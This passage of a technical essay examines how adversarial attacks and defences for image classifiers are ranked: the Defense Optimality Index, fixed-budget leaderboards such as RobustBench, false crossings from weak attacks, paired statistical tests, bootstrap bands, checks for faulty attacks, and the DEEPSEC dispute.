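| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 16 | 60.4 | 7 |

Scionis and colleagues plot C9 against C19. At a budget of 0.5, 711 of 1,000 images survive on C19 and 589 on C9, but C9 overtakes C19 at a larger budget and scores slightly higher on the index. The reversal is much larger for C8 and C19, with C19 leading by 8.9 points at 0.5 and C8 leading by 14.4 points on the index.

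C8, C9 and C19 were trained for a norm other than ℓ2, or for several norms at once. Accuracy at 0.5 and the index rank the four models trained for ℓ2 alone in the same order, except for one pair whose accuracies at 0.5 differ by a single image. For the 12 models trained for ℓ∞, accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the index disagree on the order of only three of the 66 pairs. Comparing defences in the norm they were trained for therefore removes most of these contradictions on CIFAR-10.

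The ImageNet ranking still has one substantial change, even though all ten models were trained for ℓ∞. At 4/255, I3 ranks first with 53.9% and I4 ranks fourth with 51.3%. By the index, I3 drops to fourth with 75.0, behind I4 with 79.5.

### The Defense Optimality Index

The index in these comparisons is the Defense Optimality Index. To compute it, Scionis and colleagues attack every model in the pool with their 12,000-query ensemble. For each image, they keep the largest distance that any model achieves. These distances define an imaginary composite model that is as robust on each image as the best model in the pool, and its robustness curve is called the defence frontier. The index divides areas under the robustness curves:

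index = (area for the model) / (area for the defence frontier)

Both areas extend to the budget at which the composite model fails on its last image. No model in the pool has a larger distance on any image, so each area is simply a mean attack distance:

index = (mean distance for the model) / (mean distance for the composite)

Scionis and colleagues present the index as a way to rank defences without choosing a budget. Its formula ranks them by mean distance, which gives great weight to images that need very large perturbations. In an example with ten images, G has a distance of 0.6 on every image, while H has 0.4 on eight images and 2 on the other two. K, which joins the pool later, has 10 on one of the eight images where H has 0.4, and 0.1 on the other nine.

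| Model | Accuracy at 0.5 | Mean distance | Index before K joins | Index after K joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 100% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| H | 20% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| K | 10% | 1.09 | | 0.60 |

The index reverses the order at 0.5, and K comes first because of a single image. Adding K also halves the scores of G and H although neither model has changed, which is why Scionis and colleagues keep their pool fixed. A new defence cannot reorder the existing ones, because their scores have the same denominator, whereas a new attack can reorder existing attacks on AttackBench's index.

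The scores of C9 and C19 imply that C9's mean distance is about 1.5% larger, which is too small a difference to separate the models with 1,000 images. If the distances on each model have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, the standard error of each mean is about 3%, or roughly two points on the index. Testing both models on the same images may reduce the error of the difference, but a lead of 0.9 points is still weak evidence. C19 is clearly more robust at 0.5, and the two are close to tied by mean distance.

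Whether C9's recovery matters depends on the budgets at which it happens. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 3.61 apart in ℓ2, so budgets somewhat above 0.5 can still leave the correct label clear. But the index gives equal weight to gains at every budget up to the composite's last failure. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the robustness curve matters for their purpose, since an area cannot show this.

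Giving the attacks more queries changes the order of the models very little. Scionis and colleagues computed the index with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image for eight combinations of norm and data set, and the order stayed the same in six. The choice of norm changes the order much more. For example, C6 ranks first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞ and 16th in ℓ2.

### Why the main leaderboard fixes its budgets

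According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. It ranks defences at one budget for each norm and data set. That budget is small enough that the correct label should stay the same, which is part of the definition of an adversarial perturbation. If a change is large enough to turn an image of a cat into an image of a dog, a model that answers "dog" is correct.

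Croce and colleagues also wanted to test defences under the conditions they were trained for. They cite criticism that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, used excessively large perturbations and tested models under threat models they were not trained for. By this standard, C19 would be left out of an ℓ2 ranking, which would remove its reversals against C8 and C9.

These are good reasons to set an upper limit on the budget, but they don't justify choosing one particular budget below it. A perturbation of 4/255 preserves the label at least as well as one of 8/255. Yet Risse and colleagues found that adversarial training beat margin training for several norms by six points at 4/255 and trailed it by one point at 8/255.

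A fixed budget also suits some defences better than others. Croce and colleagues note that MMA training aims for robustness at a radius adapted to each input, not at a single radius for all inputs. On the late-2020 ℓ∞ leaderboard, an MMA model ranked 33rd with 41.4% accuracy at 8/255. According to the paper, notes below the leaderboard entries point out such differences in aim, but the ranking is not adjusted for them.

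### False crossings from weak attacks

A measured crossing between two defences may not be real. If an attack misses more successful perturbations on one model than on the other, and the difference grows with the budget, the measured curves can cross even though the true ones don't. In this example, model M is truly more robust than model N at every budget:

| | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
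| M, true accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| N, true accuracy | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| M, measured accuracy | 80% | 65% | 45% |
| N, measured accuracy | 77% | 60% | 50% |

The attack overstates N's accuracy by 25 points at the largest budget and M's by only 5, so N appears to overtake M. This could happen if N's gradients become uninformative away from the original image, or if the attack's steps are too short for the larger budgets and N needs longer ones. Unequal errors can also hide a real change in ranking.

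There is good evidence that a weak attack can overstate the robustness of some models more than others. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares 10-step and 200-step PGD attacks on 42 encoders, networks that convert an input into a list of features. The share of inputs that survived 10 steps did not predict the further loss at 200 steps (rank correlation −0.006). A measure based on how far 10 steps had reduced each encoder's safety margin predicted that loss much better, with a correlation of 0.811.

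Such errors can move a model many places in a ranking. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of the defence with discontinuous output to 18.5%. Its developers had reported 52.4%, which would have placed it 22nd instead of 41st in the late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard. Croce and colleagues then gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. RobustBench tries to prevent large errors that affect some models more than others by excluding models with zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

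Smaller errors can still change the order of closely matched defences. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, C19 is eight images ahead of C5 under AutoAttack but one image behind under the 12,000-query ensemble of Scionis and colleagues.

TRADES still ranks above PGD training at 8/255 under a stronger attack. AutoAttack lowers accuracy more than BIM does, by 4.3 points for the PGD-trained network and 3.7 for TRADES, so the lead of TRADES hardly changes. The reversal in ranking between 0.05 and 0.15 is less certain, because the errors of the attacks that Dong and colleagues used could be larger at those budgets and differ more between the two networks. Running AutoAttack on both networks at 0.15 would be a simple check.

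Attacks can overestimate a defence's robustness but not underestimate it, and Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation when they compare a new defence with an established one. In ℓ∞, C9's curve after 4,000 queries already lies entirely below C6's curve after 12,000. Further queries can only lower C9's curve, so they recommend rejecting C9 without running more. They assume that the ensemble has measured C6 accurately, since a stronger attack could lower C6's curve as well.

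Proving that one model is more robust than another at a given budget requires a lower bound on the leading model's robustness. Certified methods provide one by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer on an image. Clean accuracy can be measured exactly on the test images, so certifying more than 44.0% of the images for TRADES at 8/255 would be enough to prove that PGD training and TRADES cross below that budget. This may not be possible, because certified bounds often fall far below a model's actual robustness, especially if the model was not trained for certification.

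## What to report in place of one success rate

The contradictory rankings in earlier sections have several causes. The table lists eight comparisons in which two results put different attacks or defences ahead, or one result is a tie.

| Comparison | Held fixed | One result | The conflicting result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: momentum and BIM | model, norm | momentum ahead at smaller perturbations | BIM ahead once both are near 100% | crossing |
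| Dong and colleagues: FGSM and DIM as transfer attacks on ResNet-56 | model, images, steps | FGSM ahead by 0.4 points at 8/255 | DIM's median distance smaller by 0.015 | probable crossing, near-tie at 8/255 |
| AttackBench: PGD-ℓ0 and VFGA on the undefended network | model, images, queries | PGD-ℓ0 ahead by 1.3 points in unlimited success | VFGA ahead by 15.9 points on the index | crossing |
| Risse and colleagues: adversarial and provable training | attack, images | adversarial ahead by 5 points at 1/255 | provable ahead by 19 points at 8/255 | crossing of defences |
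| Dong and colleagues: white-box BIM and DeepFool on ResNet-56 | model, images | tie at 0% accuracy at 8/255 | BIM's median distance smaller by 0.001 | saturation |
| Rajhans and Khawarev: FGSM and PGD on network traffic | model, budgets, number of steps | FGSM ahead by 6.3 points with PGD steps of 0.005 | PGD ahead by 3.9 points with steps of 0.10 | tuning |
| Scionis and colleagues: AutoAttack and the ℓ1 ensemble | models, reference budgets | AutoAttack ahead on 11 of 13 models when the ensemble has 4,000 queries | AutoAttack ahead on 3 when it has 12,000 | computation |
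| AttackBench: Auto-PGD and the Elastic-net Attack in ℓ1 | models, images, queries | Auto-PGD's original code ahead of FoolBox's Elastic-net by about 21 points | Elastic-net ahead by 27.7 points when both come from ART | software |

In all three crossings between attacks, one of the two leads is small, whereas changing the software reversed a ranking with a wide lead in both directions. A reader who finds two papers with opposite rankings should therefore compare their code, settings and query limits before concluding that the curves cross. But these eight cases are not a random sample, and few studies have changed the budget while keeping everything else the same, so crossings between attacks with wide leads in both directions may be more common than the table suggests.

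### When one budget is enough

Sometimes the threat model fixes the budget. If a defence is claimed to resist ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an adversarial example of size 1.6 does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask attackers to stay within a defence's stated limits, without which the claim would be hard to test. An evaluator checking this claim needs the attack that succeeds most often at 1.5, regardless of how the attacks compare at 0.5 or 3.

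A certificate also applies at a stated radius, and covers smaller budgets but not larger ones. Together, a certificate and an attack bound how much a better attack could achieve. Suppose a method certifies 50% of the test images at 2/255, and an attack at that budget leaves 52% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy is then between 50% and 52%, so no other attack can beat this one by more than two points. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a certificate for one set of images proves nothing about any others, so this bound applies only to the images tested.

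Leaderboards such as RobustBench must rank every entry, and dominance cannot rank entries whose curves cross. Cinà and colleagues note that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. An examiner deciding whether a system passes would have to name a limit. Fixing the budget in advance also stops the inventors of a new attack from reporting only the budget at which it does best.

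Reporting success rates at one budget is enough if the evaluator chose the budget before seeing the results, for a reason unrelated to the attacks, and if the success rates are not all close to 0% or 100%. The evaluator can then claim, for example, that "on this model and these images, attack A succeeds more often than attack B at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with 2,000 queries per image", but not that A is the stronger attack in general.

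Many papers don't give a reason for the perturbation budget they use. Risse and colleagues found customary budgets for many combinations of norm and data set, but knew of no stated reasons for them. The result at a customary budget is still worth reporting alongside a curve of success rate against budget, because it can be compared with earlier papers.

### What the alternatives hide

Every alternative to a single success rate leaves something out:

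| Report | What it adds | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Full curves | the ranking at every budget | which images each attack broke, and how much computation and tuning it took |
| Several budgets | a compact table | crossings between the chosen budgets |
| Median distance | a typical perturbation size | how the attack does on the harder half of the images |
| Area over a stated range | the size of each lead as well as its direction | where in the range each attack leads |
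| Optimality index | a score that adjusts for clean accuracy | the actual perturbation sizes, and the effect of the other attacks in the pool |

Full curves leave out the least information, but they take up space. A study of ten attacks on 13 models would need 130 of them. Risse and colleagues also acknowledge that approximating the curves for modern classifiers on large data sets takes a great deal of computation. Minimum-norm attacks reduce the computation needed.

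Testing at several budgets is a good compromise if the evaluator also calculates how large a reversal could lie between them. A success curve drawn from attack distances never falls. Between two tested budgets ε₁ and ε₂, B's success rate is therefore at most F_B(ε₂), and A's is at least F_A(ε₁), so

largest possible lead for B between ε₁ and ε₂ = F_B(ε₂) − F_A(ε₁)

If this number is zero or negative, B cannot be ahead anywhere between the two budgets. In the following example, A leads at all three tested budgets.

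| Budget | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 60% | 55% |
| 6/255 | 66% | 61% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 66% |

With only the first and last rows, B could be ahead by up to 66 − 60 = 6 points at some budget between them. Adding the middle row lowers this limit to 61 − 60 = 1 point for budgets below 6/255 and to zero for budgets above it. An evaluator can keep adding budgets until the largest possible reversal is too small to matter.

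Areas and optimality index scores are most useful for summarising results on many models, but only the index adjusts for clean accuracy. If an attack breaks no images up to a budget of 10, its area is 9 on a model with 90% clean accuracy and 6 on a model with 60%, although it failed completely on both. The index is 0 for both, so it is better for averaging over models. On a single model, an area in stated units of perturbation is easier to interpret and does not change when someone invents a new attack.

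### A procedure for comparing two attacks

The following procedure keeps the full curves as the main result and adds summary numbers where they help.

1. State the norm, the pixel scale and the range of budgets, and give a reason for the range.
2. Give both attacks the same query limit and the same number of tuning trials. Tune them on images that are not in the test set.
3. Save the attack distance for every image, including failures, along with the random seed and the number of queries.
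4. Plot the two success curves on the same axes. At one or two budgets, also plot success against queries.
5. Call one attack "stronger" without qualification only if it dominates the other over the stated range.
6. If the curves cross, give each crossing budget and say which attack leads on either side of it.
7. Report an area only with its range, and test whether other plausible ranges give the same order.

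One way to choose the range is to measure the distances between real images of different classes. In a data set of German traffic signs, Risse and colleagues found two images with different labels only 0.90 apart in ℓ2. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is more than half of this distance, so no classifier could be perfectly robust on the traffic signs at that budget, even though images in the two data sets have the same number of pixels. Risse and colleagues measured only a subset of the images, so the full data set may contain closer pairs.

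The plotted range should usually be wider than the range used for the ranking. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the horizontal axis until the attack reaches 100% success, because this exposes failures. An evaluator can plot the whole curve and mark the part relevant to the threat model.

Fixing the number of queries makes a comparison of attacks fair, but it can make a defence look stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. They suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking whether the success rate rises. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to level off within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. If doubling changes the ranking, the evaluator should report both rankings with their query limits.

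Saving every distance takes almost no storage, since 10,000 images produce only 10,000 numbers per attack. Other researchers can then compute any of the summaries above, change the range or build an attack frontier without running the attacks again. They can also run the paired tests described next, which they cannot do with published success rates alone.

### Paired tests and bootstrap bands

Suppose attacks X and Y are run on the same 1,000 images at one budget chosen in advance. The results are paired, so the images on which only one attack succeeds matter more than each attack's total number of successes.

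| | Y succeeds | Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| X succeeds | 485 | 35 |
| X fails | 15 | 465 |

X succeeds on 520 of the 1,000 images and Y on 500, a lead of 2 points. The attacks have the same outcome on 950 images, so only the other 50 help show which is ahead. X alone succeeds on 35 of these and Y alone on 15. If the attacks were equally strong at this budget, X and Y would be equally likely to be the one that succeeds on each of the 50 images. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would then be about 0.7%, so the lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of images. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

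An evaluator who ignored the pairing and treated the two success rates as independent samples would miss the difference, because its standard error would be 2.2 points, which is larger than the lead. But pairing does not always make a result significant. If X alone succeeded on 200 images and Y alone on 180, the totals would again differ by 20, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in three.

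Very small leads cannot pass the test. If the attacks differ on only two images and X succeeds on both, the probability is 50%. Even if every difference favours the same attack, the probability falls below 5% only when there are at least six differences.

The standard error of one attack's lead over another is roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of images and d is the share on which the attacks differ. If they differ on 5% of the images, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.22 points for 10,000. Detecting a lead of half a point therefore requires the larger test set.

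McNemar's test applies to one budget. If an evaluator tests a hundred budgets and reports the most favourable, some differences will look significant by chance. A bootstrap band for the whole curve avoids this problem:

1. Draw n images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep the two attacks' distances for each image together.
2. Compute the difference between the two success curves, F_X(ε) − F_Y(ε), for this sample.
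3. Find the largest gap, at any budget in the range, between this difference and the one in the original data.
4. Repeat the first three steps 2,000 times, and let m be the value that 95% of the largest gaps do not exceed.
5. Draw a band of width m above and below the original difference.

The band covers all the budgets together, with about 95% confidence. The data support a crossing if the band lies entirely above zero at one budget and entirely below zero at another. Suppose m is 2.8 points, X leads by 6.0 points at 2/255, and Y leads by 1.5 points at 12/255. At 2/255 the band runs from 3.2 to 8.8, so X's lead is well supported. At 12/255 it runs from −4.3 to 1.3, so the results don't establish that Y is ahead. The evaluator should report a lead for X at 2/255 and no clear difference at 12/255.

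The band also limits claims of dominance. Even if X is never behind on the test images, the band must include negative values where the two curves meet, at 0% and usually again near 100%. The evaluator can say that X dominates Y on these images, and that any lead for Y on similar images is probably no larger than m. The same resamples show how uncertain the medians, areas and crossing budgets are.

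These tests account for the choice of images but not for randomness in the attacks. An evaluator should run a randomised attack with several seeds, report the spread of the results, and draw both a seed and a set of images for each resample.

### Checks for a faulty attack

A statistically clear crossing can still come from a fault in one of the attacks. Carlini and colleagues developed a list of checks for evaluating defences, several of which help distinguish a real crossing from a faulty test.

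The first check is whether every attack reaches 100% success with no limit on perturbation size. An attack that levels off below 100% can make its success curve cross another attack's, as VFGA's crosses PGD-ℓ0's on AttackBench's undefended network. That crossing matters to anyone who uses VFGA in its current form, but it might disappear if the attack kept searching.

A similar check works in ℓ∞ at a finite budget. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.5 can turn any image into the same solid grey. A model gives that grey image only one label, which is correct for at most 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. An attack that leaves more than 10% accuracy at 0.5 has therefore missed perturbations that make the model misclassify.

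Iterative attacks should also beat one-step attacks, because they can correct their direction. If FGSM overtakes PGD at large budgets, PGD's steps are probably too short or too few, as in Rajhans and Khawarev's experiment, and the evaluator should retune PGD before reporting a crossing. This check works for white-box attacks but not for transfer attacks, where BIM can overfit to the substitute model and do worse than FGSM even when the code is correct.

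White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks for a similar reason. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two image by image and looking for anything the exceptions have in common. A few exceptions can be harmless, but a large number suggests that the model's gradients are misleading the white-box attack.

Pintor and colleagues turned some of these checks into automatic indicators. One detects the last-point error they had found in PGD code. Another tracks the lowest loss found so far and flags the search as unfinished if the last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement. They also point out that earlier guidelines had not solved the problem, since researchers found overestimated robustness in 13 defences published after the 2019 checklist.

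Passing every check does not prove that a test is sound. Carlini and colleagues describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient, and Pintor and colleagues say the same of a test in which no indicator gives a warning. If an unexpected crossing passes the checks, it is sensible to run a second implementation of each attack next.

An evaluation fault can have a much larger effect than a typical crossing. Sabre's developers claimed that their defence, published in 2024, cut the best attacks' success rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces this result to a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. Carlini (2024) argued in the blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the figures in Sabre's own paper were enough to show that the evaluation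 was wrong.

### The DEEPSEC dispute

DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019, was meant to compare many attacks and defences under uniform conditions. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, examined its versions of four attacks and one defence and found a significant flaw in each. Carlini also presented the critique as a poster at the conference where DEEPSEC appeared. These are the attack results that he disputed:

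| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66%, Carlini's code on the same model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95%, the official code in CleverHans |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100%, earlier published work |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100%, earlier published work |

BIM and PGD both beat FGSM in DEEPSEC, so its results pass the check that iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks. Comparing the results with those from existing code and with published figures exposed the problem. The FGSM result is the strongest evidence because both versions of the attack were run on the same model, whereas the figures from earlier work may partly reflect differences between models.

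DEEPSEC reported no measure of uncertainty. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The published 30.4% is well within this spread, but 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean, so random variation does not explain the gap between the two versions. If two attacks each varied this much, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points. Their success rates would have to differ by about 19 points for one run of each to show which is stronger with reasonable confidence.

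Different denominators in the success rates also led DEEPSEC to misrank two attacks, LLC and ILLC. LLC takes one step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC is the iterative version. Against a network with PGD training, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and only 16.3% for ILLC. But it tested the defence only on perturbations that had already fooled an undefended model, which LLC had done on 134 of 1,000 images and ILLC on all 1,000.

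| Attack | Perturbations tested on the defence | Successes | Share of those tested | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 134 | about 52 | 39% | 5.2% |
| ILLC | 1,000 | 163 | 16.3% | 16.3% |

Counting the 866 untested LLC perturbations as failures reverses the ranking. Some of them might have fooled the defended network, so 5.2% is a lower bound on LLC's success rate, and the published data are not enough to determine which attack ranks higher. The original ranking should still have prompted a check, because a one-step attack appeared to beat its iterative version.

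Another DEEPSEC table shows an attack on MNIST succeeding less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini attributed this to FGSM taking only one step. The code may therefore have worked as designed, but the result at 0.6 is still poor evidence of what a competent attacker could achieve.

DEEPSEC scored each defence by its average accuracy under all the attacks, even when the attacks used different norms. But an attacker would use whichever attack works. Suppose one attack breaks 40 of 100 images, another breaks 35, and together they break 55. The average accuracy is 62.5%, but accuracy against an attacker who tries both attacks on each image is only 45%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the second figure.

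The most contested criticism was that DEEPSEC created its perturbations on undefended models and then reused them against the defences. Carlini raised this in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), a discussion on the project's GitHub page. The project's owner replied that the paper's stated scope was an attacker who knows the original model but not the defence. He added that nobody can prove an attack adapted to a defence is the best possible one, and that users could run the attacks directly on most of the defended models by swapping the model file.

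The point about adapted attacks is correct, but it applies to every test that relies on attacks, and a weaker attack adds to the uncertainty. Stating the scope is a better justification, if the conclusions stay within it. Carlini answered that DEEPSEC's abstract and conclusions made broader claims, and that a conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against white-box attacks. Once the errors in the attack code are corrected, the paper's tables can still provide evidence about how well perturbations transfer from an undefended model, but they do not rank white-box attacks on defended models.

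When Dong and colleagues built their own benchmark, they cited these criticisms and tried to avoid the same errors.

### A model results paragraph

The next paragraph applies the procedure to two attacks, A and B. On four images, A's distances are 1, 1, 1 and 13, and B's are all 3. The norm, query limit, tuning effort and distance between classes are invented.

> Attacks A and B each had 2,000 queries per image on four test images, and 20 tuning trials on separate images. The comparison covers ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 15, because the closest images of different classes are 32 apart. Both attacks reach 100% success. A succeeds more often at budgets from 1 up to 3 (75% against 0%), and B succeeds more often from 3 up to 13 (100% against 75%). They tie at all other budgets. The median distance is 1 for A and 3 for B. The area under the robustness curve up to 15, where smaller is better for the attack,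 is 4 for A and 3 for B, but A has the smaller area for any upper limit between 1 and 9. Exact paired tests give p = 0.25 for A's lead and p = 1 for B's, so four images are too few to show that either lead would hold on other images.
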